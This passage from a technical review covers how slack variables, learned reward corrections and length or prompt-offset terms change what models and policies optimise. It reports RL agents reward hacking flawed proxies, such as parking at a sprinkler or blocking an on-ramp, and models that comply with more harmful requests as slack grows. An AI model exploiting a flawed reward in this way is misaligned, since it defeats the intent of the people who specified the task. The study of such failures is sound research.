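| Fixed penalty | 0.32 | 16 | 105 |
| Average constraint | 0.31 | 18 | 120 |
| One constraint per example | 0.09 | 9.4 | 2.4 |

The ranking column exaggerates the difference. Ranking scores have no natural unit, and the models with average constraints produced much larger scores, so their mistakes look larger too. Users would notice whether the correct passage appears near the top. It was among the top three for 81% of queries with the strictest average constraint and for 90% with separate constraints, with almost the same brevity score.

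That strictest average constraint is also a real example of an average hiding a bad tail. The mean constraint loss was −155, well within the permitted range, while the worst 5% of queries averaged +145. As the required average margin rose from 50 to 100, the mean improved from −59 to −155, but the average for the worst 5% worsened from +112 to +145.

In tool calling, the Llama model trained with an average constraint performed unevenly across response types. Its F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms, was 87.1 for recognising that it could not answer but only 60.2 for asking follow-up questions. With separate constraints, the scores were 79.1 and 77.2. However, CPO, an existing preference-training method, reached a higher overall F1 on this model than separate constraints did, at 80.1 against 78.5.

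The fourth variant adds a slack variable u for each example, penalized by βu². The slack variables don't appear in the training code because they reduce algebraically to a rescaling of the multipliers and a penalty on the multipliers' size. They can still be recovered, since at the solution each example's slack equals its multiplier divided by 2β. Varying β on the safety task gave the following results.

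| Model | Divergence from reference | Win rate | Harmful prompts refused | Responses judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slack | 0.15 | 45.0% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| β = 20 | 0.10 | 46.8% | 73.0% | 76.6% |
| β = 10 | 0.09 | 48.4% | 49.3% | 61.2% |
| β = 5 | 0.09 | 49.9% | 21.0% | 45.8% |
| Before safety training | 0 | 50.0% | 0% | 29.9% |

The divergence is the training objective, so lower is better. The win rate is the share of ordinary instructions on which an AI judge preferred the model's answer to the one it gave before safety training. A response counted as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". A separate classifier judged harmlessness.

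As the penalty on slack decreases, the objective and the win rate both improve, but the model complies with more harmful requests. When β drops from 10 to 5, the objective stays at 0.09 and refusals fall by more than half. Anyone who judged these runs by the objective would choose one of the least safe models. Since the raters had agreed on the training data, it is hard to argue that the slack was correcting bad requirements here.

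The tool-calling results offer slightly better support for resilience. Slack raised the overall F1 from 78.5 to 78.8 on one model and from 83.5 to 83.8 on the other, but these gains are about the size of the variation between runs. Slack also did not clearly beat the cruder average constraint on safety. An average constraint with a 70.0% refusal rate had a win rate of 44.2%, and 88.0% of its responses were judged harmless. The model with β = 20 was more helpful at a similar refusal rate, but its responses were less often judged harmless.

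Hounie and his co-authors also describe two failures of separate constraints. On another safety dataset, the constraints changed the losses on training examples but hardly affected those on test examples. On a set of preference pairs, the model trained with them ranked 5% more of the training pairs correctly but no more of the test pairs. Enforcing the constraint loss on every example does not make it a better proxy.

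### Slack as a margin

In some methods, a slack variable instead measures how far a quantity is below its limit, and it cannot allow the limit to be exceeded.

Wiedemann and his co-authors trained a network to fit a curve that was required never to fall. The training data were 100 noisy observations of a curve that falls slightly in the middle, so they conflicted with the requirement. A second network, the neural slack variable, takes the same input x and outputs only positive numbers. Training pulls the slope of the fitted curve towards this output by penalising the squared difference between them. If the two match, the slope is positive.

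They repeated the experiment with 100 random starting points and checked each curve at 10,000 places. With neural slack, all 100 curves were free of violations. An augmented Lagrangian, which combines multipliers with a quadratic penalty, produced 73 such curves, and the penalty method and plain multipliers produced 2 each. The researchers' explanation is that a penalty has no effect once the curve satisfies the constraint, so later training steps can make the curve violate it again. The slack term still affects training at that point, because the slack network never matches the slope exactly. The counts overstate how badly the penalty method did, since its curves fell at only about 0.6% of the places checked, and very gently. But even slight violations cause trouble in applications such as option pricing.

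This kind of slack cannot absorb the conflict between the data and the requirement, so the fit gets worse. The average error was 0.078 without any constraint and 0.096 with neural slack. Part of the increase comes from the method rather than the requirement, because a network that can only produce rising curves also passed all 100 times, with an error of 0.085.

A learned margin can still fail. When Wiedemann and colleagues made one type of slack network too large, its output collapsed towards zero and forced the main curve almost flat. The curve still passed every slope check, but its average error rose above 1. The method also became less reliable with more inputs. In a test that required convex functions, it succeeded every time with two inputs but never with four or five.

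Wang, Fang and Zhang (2026), in *DiffSlack*, apply the idea to planning a vehicle's path under 200 constraints on collisions, curvature and the spacing of waypoints. They write each constraint g(p) ≤ 0 on a path p as

g(p) + s² = 0

Since s² cannot be negative, any solution of this equation satisfies the constraint. The network predicts the path and the values of s, and a further layer adjusts both until the equations nearly hold. The adjustment changes s more readily than the path, so the path moves no more than necessary. The method assumes that a permissible path exists. If none does, the equations have no solution, and an engineer can see that the remaining error stays above zero.

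### Safety filters in robotics

A safety filter takes the action a robot's controller proposes and replaces it with the closest action that keeps the robot safe. Its designers describe safety with a barrier function, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter limits how fast this function may fall, and the limit gets stricter as the robot approaches an unsafe state.

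Sometimes no available action meets this condition. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so braking cannot prevent it from hitting an obstacle 30 metres straight ahead. Tayal and co-authors warn that limits on the controls can make a filter's optimisation problem unsolvable in this way. The filter must still send the motors a command, and slack ensures that the problem always has a solution.

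*Learning Differentiable Safety-Critical Control using Control Barrier Functions* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses slack for this reason while training a filter to suit different environments, and removes the slack at test time. The filter loosens the condition by δ² and adds a penalty of ζδ². This penalty is quadratic in δ but linear in the amount of loosening, so a high enough ζ keeps the slack at zero wherever a safe action exists.

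How high the penalty must be may change during training, as the worked example shows. The target in that example can represent the action a controller requests, and the limit can represent the safety condition. With a penalty of 4 per unit of slack, the filter changes a request for 3 to 1, the largest safe action, but changes a request for 5 to 3. If engineers train the controller through the filter and reward it only for performance, it can learn to make more extreme requests, because these get more slack. To prevent this, the training loss must also penalize slack, with a penalty that rises as the requests become more extreme. Removing the slack at test time, as Ma and colleagues do, restores the strict condition, but the problem then has no solution in some states.

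Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, allow slack during operation, but only in the barrier condition. They learn the barrier function from data, so it may be wrong, and they let the filter relax the condition at a quadratic penalty. The limits on steering and acceleration are physical, so they get no slack. By the arithmetic above, the quadratic penalty produces a little slack whenever the barrier condition changes the controller's action.

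In simulated races, the filter's optimization problem had a solution at all 74,590 control steps. The slack guarantees a solution, so this is not evidence of safety. The crash counts are better evidence. On 200 new track layouts at 4 metres per second, the planner collided or left the track 12 times without the filter and never with it. With the filter, completed runs rose from 168 to 169 and stalled runs from 20 to 31.

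## Learned additions to a hand-written reward

Designers who suspect that a reward is wrong can leave it as written and learn an addition to it from human preferences. The corrected reward is

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Here s is the state of the world before an action, a is the action, and s′ is the state that follows. One such step is a transition, and a whole run is a trajectory. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. People compare pairs of trajectories and choose the one they prefer, and training fits g, usually a neural network, to give the preferred trajectories higher corrected returns.

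This form fits any proxy, however bad. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give two practical reasons to use it. The correction g may be simpler than the whole reward and so take fewer preferences to learn, and engineers can use their expectations about the proxy's errors when they fit it. Whether g repairs an error or hides it depends on how engineers fit g and which trajectories people compare.

### Fitting the correction to preferences alone

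*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) presents the simplest version, Residual Reward Modeling, which was developed for robots. The method fits g with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and gives it the proxy's value as an extra input. The network's last layer keeps g between −1 and 1, so g can change the gap between two transitions by at most 2. If the proxy puts the wrong transition ahead by more than that, g cannot reverse the order.

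In simulated tasks such as pressing a button or unlocking a door, training on the uncorrected rewards reached a success rate of at most 60%. Adding the learned correction g raised the rate to 100%. The method also did better than PEBBLE, which learns the whole reward from preferences. On a real robot arm that had to pick up a block and carry it to a target, policies trained with g for 600,000 simulated steps succeeded in 85% of attempts, while PEBBLE's policies never succeeded.

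A program that knew the true reward supplied most of these preferences. In one other test, five volunteers made 400 judgements, and the method again learned faster than PEBBLE. But the volunteers could see a total reward above each clip, which may have influenced their judgements.

Cao and colleagues also reversed the sign of a proxy, so that it rewarded the robot for keeping away from the things it was supposed to reach. Ordinary reinforcement learning on this reward failed, but with the correction the success rate was again 100%. They explain that g learned to associate low proxy values with preferred behaviour, which in effect undid the sign reversal. The method also worked with a proxy made of random numbers.

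This robustness is impressive, but it means that a perfect success rate doesn't show whether the hand-written reward is sensible, random or backwards. An engineer who saw only the success rate and later reused the hand-written reward without the learned term g could end up with a robot that avoids the button.

### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed Preference-Based Reward Repair for proxies that lead to very bad behaviour. It requires a reference policy, which can be mediocre, and it repeats four steps:

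1. Train a policy on the current corrected reward. In the first round g is zero, so this is the proxy itself.
2. Run the trained policy and the reference policy equally often, and pair every trajectory from one with every trajectory from the other.
3. Collect a preference for each pair and add it to those from earlier rounds.
4. Refit g from scratch on the whole collection.

Training favours whatever behaviour the reward overrates, so the comparisons in step 2 concentrate on behaviour that exploits the flaw. The reference policy provides contrasting behaviour for those comparisons.

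For step 4, the method sorts the pairs into two groups. D⁺ contains the pairs that the original proxy ranks as people did, and D⁻ contains the rest. The loss has three parts:

L(g) = L_pref + λ₁ × (average over D⁺ of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²) + λ₂ × (average over D⁻ of g(τ_preferred)²)

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the two trajectories in a pair, and g(τ) is the total correction along a trajectory. L_pref is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for the corrected reward. The second part pulls g towards zero on pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly, on the assumption that its rewards there are right. On pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly, the third part pulls g towards zero only for the trajectory people preferred, so g can still lower the reward of the other trajectory.

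The researchers set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 10 divided by the number of pairs in D⁺. The two penalties therefore weaken as D⁺ grows, which lets g override the proxy if the assumptions behind the penalties are wrong.

### Lowering one trajectory or raising the other

Suppose the proxy gives trajectory A a return of 10 and trajectory B a return of 6, but people prefer B, which is really better by 1. To give B a lead of 1, g must shift the difference by 5. It can lower A's return by 5 or raise B's by 5, and L_pref is 0.31 either way because it depends only on the lead. The third part of the loss is zero if g lowers A's return and 25λ₂ if g raises B's, so the fitting lowers A's.

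The two solutions have different consequences once other trajectories are available. The table adds trajectories C and D, which nobody has compared yet. We assume that g leaves them unchanged.

| Trajectory | Proxy | True return | After lowering A | After raising B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, from the trained policy | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B, from the reference policy | 6 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| C, not yet tried | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
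| D, not yet tried | 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 |

If g lowers A's return, C has the highest return, so the next policy produces C, which is better than both A and B. If g instead raises B's return, the next policy copies the reference policy. The following round then compares B with B, which provides no new information, so the search ends.

If C were another exploit, lowering A would lead the next policy to C. People would then compare C with B and reject C, and g would lower C as well. A proxy with many flaws takes many rounds to correct, but each round removes one flaw.

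*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) independently supports treating overestimates as the more urgent problem. It proves that policy-gradient training can stall for an arbitrarily long time around a mediocre output if the policy already produces that output more often than the best one. Underrating the mediocre output can speed up learning, and raising B has the opposite effect. The proofs cover only a simple kind of policy responding to a single prompt.

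*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that, for language models trained with a KL penalty, the damage from a flawed proxy depends on the exponential of the ratio of the overestimate to the penalty's weight. With a weight of 1, overrating a response by 4 multiplies its odds relative to a correctly scored response by about 55, so a few large overestimates can dominate what the model writes.

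Trajectory D shows the weakness of this approach. When the policy produces C, people prefer it to B, and the proxy also scores it higher. The second part of the loss then holds g at zero, and the policy stops changing. The policy never tries D, the best of the four, because the proxy underrates it by 9. Hatgis-Kessell and his co-authors give a similar example in which their method reaches only a second-best result. Every preference from that last round agrees with the corrected reward, so pairwise accuracy would not reveal the remaining error.

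Mistaken judgements also weaken the repair. If someone picks A over B by accident, the judgement matches the proxy, so the pair goes into D⁺ and the loss pulls the correction on A back towards zero.

### The experiments

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks whose proxies are known to cause reward hacking.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Result of training on it |
|---|---|---|
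| Set lockdown rules in a pandemic | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict rules stay in force when few people are infected |
| Give insulin to a diabetes patient | Puts the cost of treatment first, leaving out the true measure of health risk | The policy saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Control autonomous cars near an on-ramp | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | The cars block the ramp |
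| Water all the tomatoes on a small grid | Counts tomatoes as watered when the agent visits a sprinkler | The agent goes to the sprinkler and stays there |

The four reference policies were modest. One imitated real governments' lockdown strategies, another a standard insulin controller, and a third a model of human driving. The fourth had learned to water only some of the tomatoes.

A program again stood in for human judges. It compared whole trajectories by their true returns, with slight randomness in its choices. The researchers explain that this many expert judgements would have cost too much, which is plausible. The method needs fewer preferences than its rivals, but each round of the pandemic task still used 6,241 comparisons, and even the traffic and tomato tasks used 361.

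Of the five main alternatives, one trained on the uncorrected proxy while keeping the policy close to the reference policy. The other four either learned a reward from scratch or used Residual Reward Modeling, each with and without such a constraint.

The main results average three runs per method, each with a different random seed. After two reward updates, Preference-Based Reward Repair performed much better than every alternative on three tasks and matched learning from scratch on the traffic task. By the end, it had also outperformed every reference policy.

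Three runs are few for methods whose results vary this much, so the researchers added six more and averaged the middle five of the nine. The lead over each alternative was statistically significant in at least one round on every task except traffic. No alternative was significantly better on any task after preference collection began.

#### Why the plain loss did worse

Residual Reward Modeling did poorly on the tomato task even with many preferences. Its first policy headed for the sprinkler and passed three tomatoes on the way. The method collected preferences only between that policy's trajectories, and these preferences favoured trajectories that visited more of the three tomatoes. The learned correction g therefore raised the reward along the route to the sprinkler. The next policy took the same route, and the tomatoes elsewhere on the grid remained unexplored. The correction was learned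 from real preferences but left the original error in place.

The researchers suspect that the method succeeded on robots because the proxies there already led towards the goal. That explanation does not fit the reversed proxy well, since the method succeeded even though this proxy led away from the goal. Another possible reason is that a reversed sign is the same error everywhere, so a network that sees the proxy's value can fix it with one simple rule. The sprinkler error is local, so the network has to learn from the data that one place is different.

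To separate the effect of the loss from that of the comparisons, the researchers ran an ablation that kept the comparisons with the reference policy but fitted g with L_pref alone. Performance became less stable, and the average true return fell on all four tasks. In the tomato task, the reference policy watered only three tomatoes, but people usually preferred its trajectories to those of the sprinkler policy. Fitting with L_pref therefore raised the reward for the reference policy's actions, including poor ones (the "raise B" solution from the worked example), and later policies copied them.

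The new loss was not enough by itself either. With it added, both versions of Residual Reward Modeling still needed more preferences than the full method on every task except traffic. Removing only one of the two penalties hurt performance on just two tasks. The penalty on correctly ranked pairs mattered more for the pandemic task, and the penalty on preferred trajectories more for the insulin task.

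#### Where the repair reaches its limits

The method can work even when the proxy reward is too low in some cases. When the researchers used a tomato proxy that punished visits to three of the nine tomatoes, the method still came close to the best possible result but needed more preferences. It did not come close when they replaced the proxy with a random neural network. The penalties in the loss rely on the proxy being at least partly correct, which a random network is not. Residual Reward Modeling had worked with random rewards on a robot task, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

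The quality of the reference policy mattered surprisingly little, and even a randomly initialised one gave almost the same results. Noise in the simulated judges' labels mattered more, and performance on the tomato task dropped when the researchers added enough noise to lower the judges' accuracy to 75% on pairs they had labelled correctly 90% of the time.

They also trained new policies on the repaired rewards from different random seeds. With the original amount of training, the new policies did nearly as well as possible on the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. With longer training, results stayed the same or improved on the traffic and pandemic tasks, but true performance on the insulin task eventually got worse.

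As with the simple machine, the likely cause is that the policies had left the range of the data. The preferences covered only what policies did after the original amount of training. The researchers advise training for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible, but it limits how far anyone can trust the repaired reward.

### What the theorem guarantees

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the repaired reward leads to a policy at least as good as the reference policy. The judges must always prefer the trajectory with less regret under the true reward, where regret is the return that a trajectory's actions lose compared with the best possible actions. They must also compare every trajectory that the trained policy can produce with every one that the reference policy can produce. The repaired reward must agree with all their judgements,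 and the two penalties must shrink to zero.

Suppose two successive rounds then produce the same policy. This policy is optimal for the corrected reward, so its trajectories have zero regret under that reward, and no reference trajectory can have less. Because the corrected reward agrees with every judgement, the judges never preferred a reference trajectory to one of the policy's. The policy's true regret is therefore no greater than the reference policy's, and its expected true return is at least as high.

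Under its conditions, the theorem guarantees only that the resulting policy does at least as well as the reference policy, which may itself be bad. It does not guarantee that g is accurate or that the policy will ever stop changing. In the worked example, both ways of fitting g satisfy the guarantee, since C has a true return of 8, B has 6, and the reference policy earns 6. The experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions, because the simulated judges made random mistakes and compared returns instead of regret.

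A second theorem covers a version that sometimes compares the two policies the data leave most uncertain. If returns are linear in known features, the total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds roughly halves the average shortfall per round. This extra exploration could help with cases like trajectory D, but the researchers left it out of their main experiments because it is intractable for complicated rewards.

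### Reading the correction as a record of repairs

A designer might hope to learn from g what was wrong with the original reward. For example, if g is strongly negative whenever an autonomous car stops on the on-ramp, the designer can conclude that the original reward overrates blocked ramps and rewrite it.

How far this works depends on the loss. In the worked example, the correction that raises B suggests that the proxy undervalued B by 5, although the proxy had B exactly right. The correction that lowers A locates the error correctly. In the tomato task, a designer reading the g from Residual Reward Modeling would conclude that the three tomatoes near the sprinkler should earn more reward, and would find nothing that points to the sprinkler. A negative g from Preference-Based Reward Repair is better evidence, but partly because the loss is built on the assumption that most errors are overestimates,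 so finding mostly negative corrections does not confirm that assumption.

Values for single transitions can mislead even with the better loss. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a well-known way to change a reward without changing which policy is best. For any function Φ of the state, one can add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the factor that makes later rewards count less. Take γ = 1 and let Φ be 5 at one road junction and 0 everywhere else. The addition is then +5 for entering the junction and −5 for leaving it. Someone reading g would see a large bonus and a large penalty, but they cancel out for every car that passes through.

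Preferences between whole trajectories that start and end in the same states cannot reveal such a term. The penalties in Preference-Based Reward Repair do not remove it either, because they apply to the total of g along a trajectory, which is zero. Designers should therefore check the sum of g over whole trajectories before drawing conclusions from its value at one step.

A value near zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that people agreed with the proxy or that no policy behaved that way. In the worked example, g is zero for D even though the proxy's error is largest there. Because each round refits g from scratch, the final network does not preserve the order of the repairs. A designer who wants that history has to save g after every round, along with the trajectories that people compared.

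A correction built from named features would be easier to interpret than one computed by a neural network. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses such features, although it builds a whole reward instead of correcting a proxy. Language models propose a few measurable features, such as the share of the population in critical condition and the severity of the lockdown. The method then learns one weight per feature from preferences between imagined outcomes. A forgotten political cost could appear as a negative weight on lockdown severity, which a health official could understand and dispute.

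Readable weights can still be wrong. The researchers gave a language model a very detailed description of the true reward and used its preferences to learn a reward. They measured how well the learned reward ranked 500 real trajectories, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true reward and 0 is no relation. The score was 0.84 for a reward that put the diabetes patient's health first, but only 0.20 for one that balanced speed against safe distances in traffic.

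## Prompt offsets and length terms in reward models

Chatbot developers usually learn the whole reward from human preferences, so there is no hand-written part to compare a correction with. They may still want to separate out parts of the learned score. One is the prompt offset, which is the same for all responses to a prompt and which preference training leaves undetermined. Another depends on response length, and developers often try to remove it because reward models tend to favour long answers.

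### What a prompt offset leaves unchanged

Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x. Adding an offset c(x) to the scores of all responses to x does not change the differences between them, so the Bradley–Terry loss, the pairwise accuracy and which response scores highest also stay the same.

As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out, the offset does not affect the best policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty either. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to

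π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the reference model. An offset multiplies this expression by exp(c(x)/β) for every response to the prompt, and the common factor disappears because the probabilities must add up to 1.

The offset matters when developers filter responses across prompts. To extend the earlier example, suppose two prompts have three responses each. People rate the first prompt's responses 4, 3 and 2, and the second prompt's responses 2, 1 and 0. A developer keeps the two highest-scoring responses of the six.

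| Scores | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Ratings of the two kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the ratings | 4, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 4 and 3 | 3.5 |
| 5 added for prompt 2 | 4, 3, 2 | 7, 6, 5 | 2 and 1 | 1.5 |
| Each prompt's mean subtracted | 1, 0, −1 | 1, 0, −1 | 4 and 2 | 3.0 |

All three sets of scores have the same loss and order every pair correctly. Subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary 5 points, but it also removes the information that the first prompt has better responses. Whether subtracting the mean helps in practice depends on how much of a real reward model's offset is error and how much reflects real differences in response quality between prompts.

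### Measuring selection across prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed the Poolwise protocol to measure this kind of selection. The user supplies a pool of scored responses, an independent quality label for each, and the number to keep. The protocol keeps the highest-scoring responses and reports their average label. It separately reports pairwise accuracy within prompts, and repeats the selection on resampled sets of prompts to estimate uncertainty.

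The main test used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public collection of responses that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Each prompt had four responses, and 30% of all responses, or 454, were kept. A random selection would have an average rating of 2.83. Selections made with six released reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, and sorting by the ratings themselves gave 3.73.

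Each model's shortfall from 3.73 has two parts. If someone who knew the ratings chose how many responses to take from each prompt, but kept the model's order within prompts, the average would rise by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order within prompts would then add only 0.035 to 0.055. Pairwise accuracy measures only the second part, which is roughly a tenth of the shortfall. Each response had a single rater, so some of the shortfall comes from noise in the ratings that no reward model could remove.

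### Training with the right mean, a wrong mean or none

A loss that compares scores directly with ratings does constrain the offset. For the responses to one prompt, the average squared error splits exactly into

(variance of the errors within the prompt) + (mean score − mean rating)²

The first part concerns only the differences between responses, and the second determines the offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models with both parts, with only the first part, and with both parts but each prompt's mean rating replaced by that of a different prompt. The last condition tests whether any target for the offset would help, even an uninformative one. Everything else was the same, including the base models, the training data and the five random seeds.

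They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts and tested them on 1,123 others, again keeping 30% of the responses. The last two columns show how much the right means improved the selection.

| Parameters | Pairwise accuracy, right means | Pairwise accuracy, no means | Gain over no means | Gain over wrong means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.734 | 0.742 | 0.095 | 0.122 |
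| 1.7 billion | 0.753 | 0.761 | 0.118 | 0.111 |

Like the larger models, the smaller ones had higher pairwise accuracy but made worse selections without means. Including means helped for every seed. Wrong means did about as badly as none, so the benefit came from the information in the ratings.

A second experiment, on preference pairs from HelpSteer2, gives weaker support. Using the right means improved the selection by 0.060 points over using no means and by 0.180 over ordinary Bradley–Terry training. But pairwise accuracy also rose, from 0.650 with no means to 0.681 with the right ones, so a better offset cannot explain the whole gain.

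### What subtracting the offset costs

Developers who cannot retrain a reward model can estimate its offset and subtract it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski call one such method reference centering. Two small language models each write six extra responses to every prompt, and developers subtract the average score of these twelve from each candidate's score. The ranking of candidates within each prompt stays the same.

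Centering made the selection worse for all six released models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the model that lost most, centering replaced half of the selected responses. The new responses had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced, which accounts for the loss (0.5 × 0.66 = 0.33). Centering generally moved selections away from prompts with good responses and towards prompts with poor ones, as in the last row of the worked example. When the researchers tuned the fraction of the offset to subtract, the best value was zero in all but one case.

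Two closed models that acted as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, had similar results, losing 0.10 and 0.22 points. On a test of instruction following, the share of selected responses that followed their instructions fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, five of the six reward models selected summaries with less of the important content, and the sixth hardly changed.

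The offset was far from accurate, however. On HelpSteer, differences between prompts made up 45% to 65% of the variation in scores, but only 26% of the variation in human ratings. On HelpSteer2, they made up 34% to 64% of the variation in the six reward models' scores and almost none of the variation in ratings. For five of the six models, a cutoff score that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2. The offset still contains a useful signal, and simple recalibration did not clearly improve on the raw scores.

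This counts against removing prompt offsets by default. Anyone who wants to remove one should first compare the responses selected with and without it on a rated sample. The effect on a model trained on the selected data is less clear. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no difference between models trained on data filtered with raw and with centred scores. But the AI judges in that test usually changed their verdict when the order of the two answers changed, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

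### Fitting a length term and throwing it away

People choose the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets, according to figures cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). Some of this preference is reasonable, because longer answers can contain more useful detail, but reward models also favour length for its own sake. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps in mathematical solutions by duplicating text or having a language model rewrite them more verbosely. The longer versions consistently scored higher, even though their meaning and correctness had not changed.

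The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each word or token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). Other methods learn a length term alongside the quality score, then discard it and use only the quality score for reinforcement learning. The preference loss depends on the difference in total score between two responses, not on how that total is split between quality and length, so each of these methods needs something else in training to move the effect of length into the length term.

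Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, relied on a difference in capacity, training a 7-billion-parameter main reward model together with a 560-million-parameter "bias-only" model. The method multiplies the two outputs, a technique called product of experts, and fits the product to human preferences. The small model has a higher learning rate, and random noise added to its input makes the meaning hard to recover but leaves the length visible. In the θ + b example, a higher learning rate moved most of the fit into the correction by accident, and here the researchers use the same effect on purpose.

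Nothing in this design makes the small model learn length, and the results vary. Zheng and colleagues tested it on reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution, using them to pick the best of 16 solutions from each of three language models. The chosen solutions became shorter for all three, but accuracy rose for one, from 57.9% to 59.2%, and fell for the other two, from 48.2% to 46.3% and from 44.8% to 43.9%. Their own method also uses a noisy bias estimator, but adds a direct penalty on length and trains the estimator to correlate with length. It raised accuracy for all three, to 61.5%, 49.3% and 45.9%.

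Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the length term an explicit target instead. Their reward model has one shared network with two heads, which are final layers that each turn the network's internal features into a score. The ordinary preference loss applies to the sum of the quality score Q and the length score L. Training also minimises

|correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length

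so that L follows length as closely as possible and Q does not follow it at all. A further penalty keeps the two heads from using the same features. Setting every weight in the quality head to zero would also satisfy these penalties, so the method fixes the size of each head's weights. Developers discard the length head before reinforcement learning.

The quality score's correlation with length was −0.03. In a small study with eight students, raters preferred the policies trained on this score to policies of similar average length trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

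This kind of correlation measures only a straight-line relationship. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) therefore learn the shape of the bias. They first train an ordinary reward model, so that there is a bias to measure, and then train a small network to predict the reward from length alone. After that, they alternately train the small network for eight steps to fit the reward model's current bias and the reward model for eight steps to predict human preferences while avoiding correlation with the small network's output.

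The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, sometimes declining slightly. A fixed penalty per token that was right for short answers would therefore penalize long ones too much. When the corrected reward model picked the best of eight responses, its picks averaged 125 tokens instead of 148. Their win rate, adjusted for the judge's preference for length, rose from 68.3% to 72.6%.

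### What pairwise accuracy conceals

Both groups split their test pairs by whether people had preferred the longer response, which they had in 66% of pairs in Chen and colleagues' OpenAssistant data and 58% in Zhao and colleagues' Anthropic data. The last column below, calculated from these shares and the accuracies, shows roughly how often each model scored the longer response higher.

| Reward model | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when people preferred the longer | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter | Longer response scored higher |
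|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant data, ordinary | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% | 78% |
| OpenAssistant data, quality head only | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% | 73% |
| Anthropic data, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Anthropic data, after bias fitting | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |

Both corrections lower overall accuracy slightly. An engineer who looked only at that number would see no reason to prefer the corrected models, and would miss that the first model did worse than chance when people preferred the shorter answer.

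The quality head's scores have almost no correlation with length, but it still scores the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, more often than people preferred the longer one. This is possible because training computes the correlation over a batch of responses to different prompts, while each test pair comes from a single prompt.

Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 words with scores of 1 and 2, and another has responses of 300 and 400 words with scores of 0.5 and 1.5. The longer response scores one point higher for each prompt, yet the correlation between score and length over all four responses is zero. The second prompt's lower offset cancels the length bias in the correlation, and the preference loss stays the same because it does not depend on offsets. Training to reduce this correlation can therefore hide a length bias with prompt offsets instead of removing it.

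This may be what happened with the quality head, although accuracy depends only on which score is higher, while a correlation also depends on the size of the difference. Lamparth and colleagues provide more direct evidence using a different method. After training, they fit the local trend of reward against length and subtract it. On a set of general instructions, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length over all responses fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Within individual prompts, the four strongest models ended up favouring shorter responses, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. On mathematics problems, all five favoured longer responses after the correction, and the four strongest did so more than before.

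### How much correlation should remain

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, December 2025) describes a method that can also catch nonlinear relationships. A small classifier uses the reward model's internal features for two responses to predict which is longer. The reward model trains on the usual preference loss plus a penalty on the information its features give the classifier.

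On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.533 to 0.468. This was the lowest value among the methods compared, including the product of experts, but most of the correlation remained. Comparing 0.468 with the quality head's −0.03 would be misleading, because the data differ and Chen and colleagues trained directly on the correlation.

Li and colleagues point out that people often prefer detailed answers, which are usually longer. A correlation of zero between reward and length is therefore not obviously the right goal. Here, though, much of the remaining correlation is probably bias, because RM-Bench presents every answer, correct or incorrect, in three versions (short, long, and long with formatting), and the longer versions are no more likely to be correct. The correlation is computed across all prompts, so prompt offsets may also contribute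 to it.

Policies trained with this reward model did well even though the correlation with length fell so little. Training Llama 3.1 8B with it raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 62.8 to 66.2, while subtracting a fixed penalty per token lowered the average to 61.4. Correlation with length seems to be a poor guide to how useful a correction is.

### Where the optimisation goes instead

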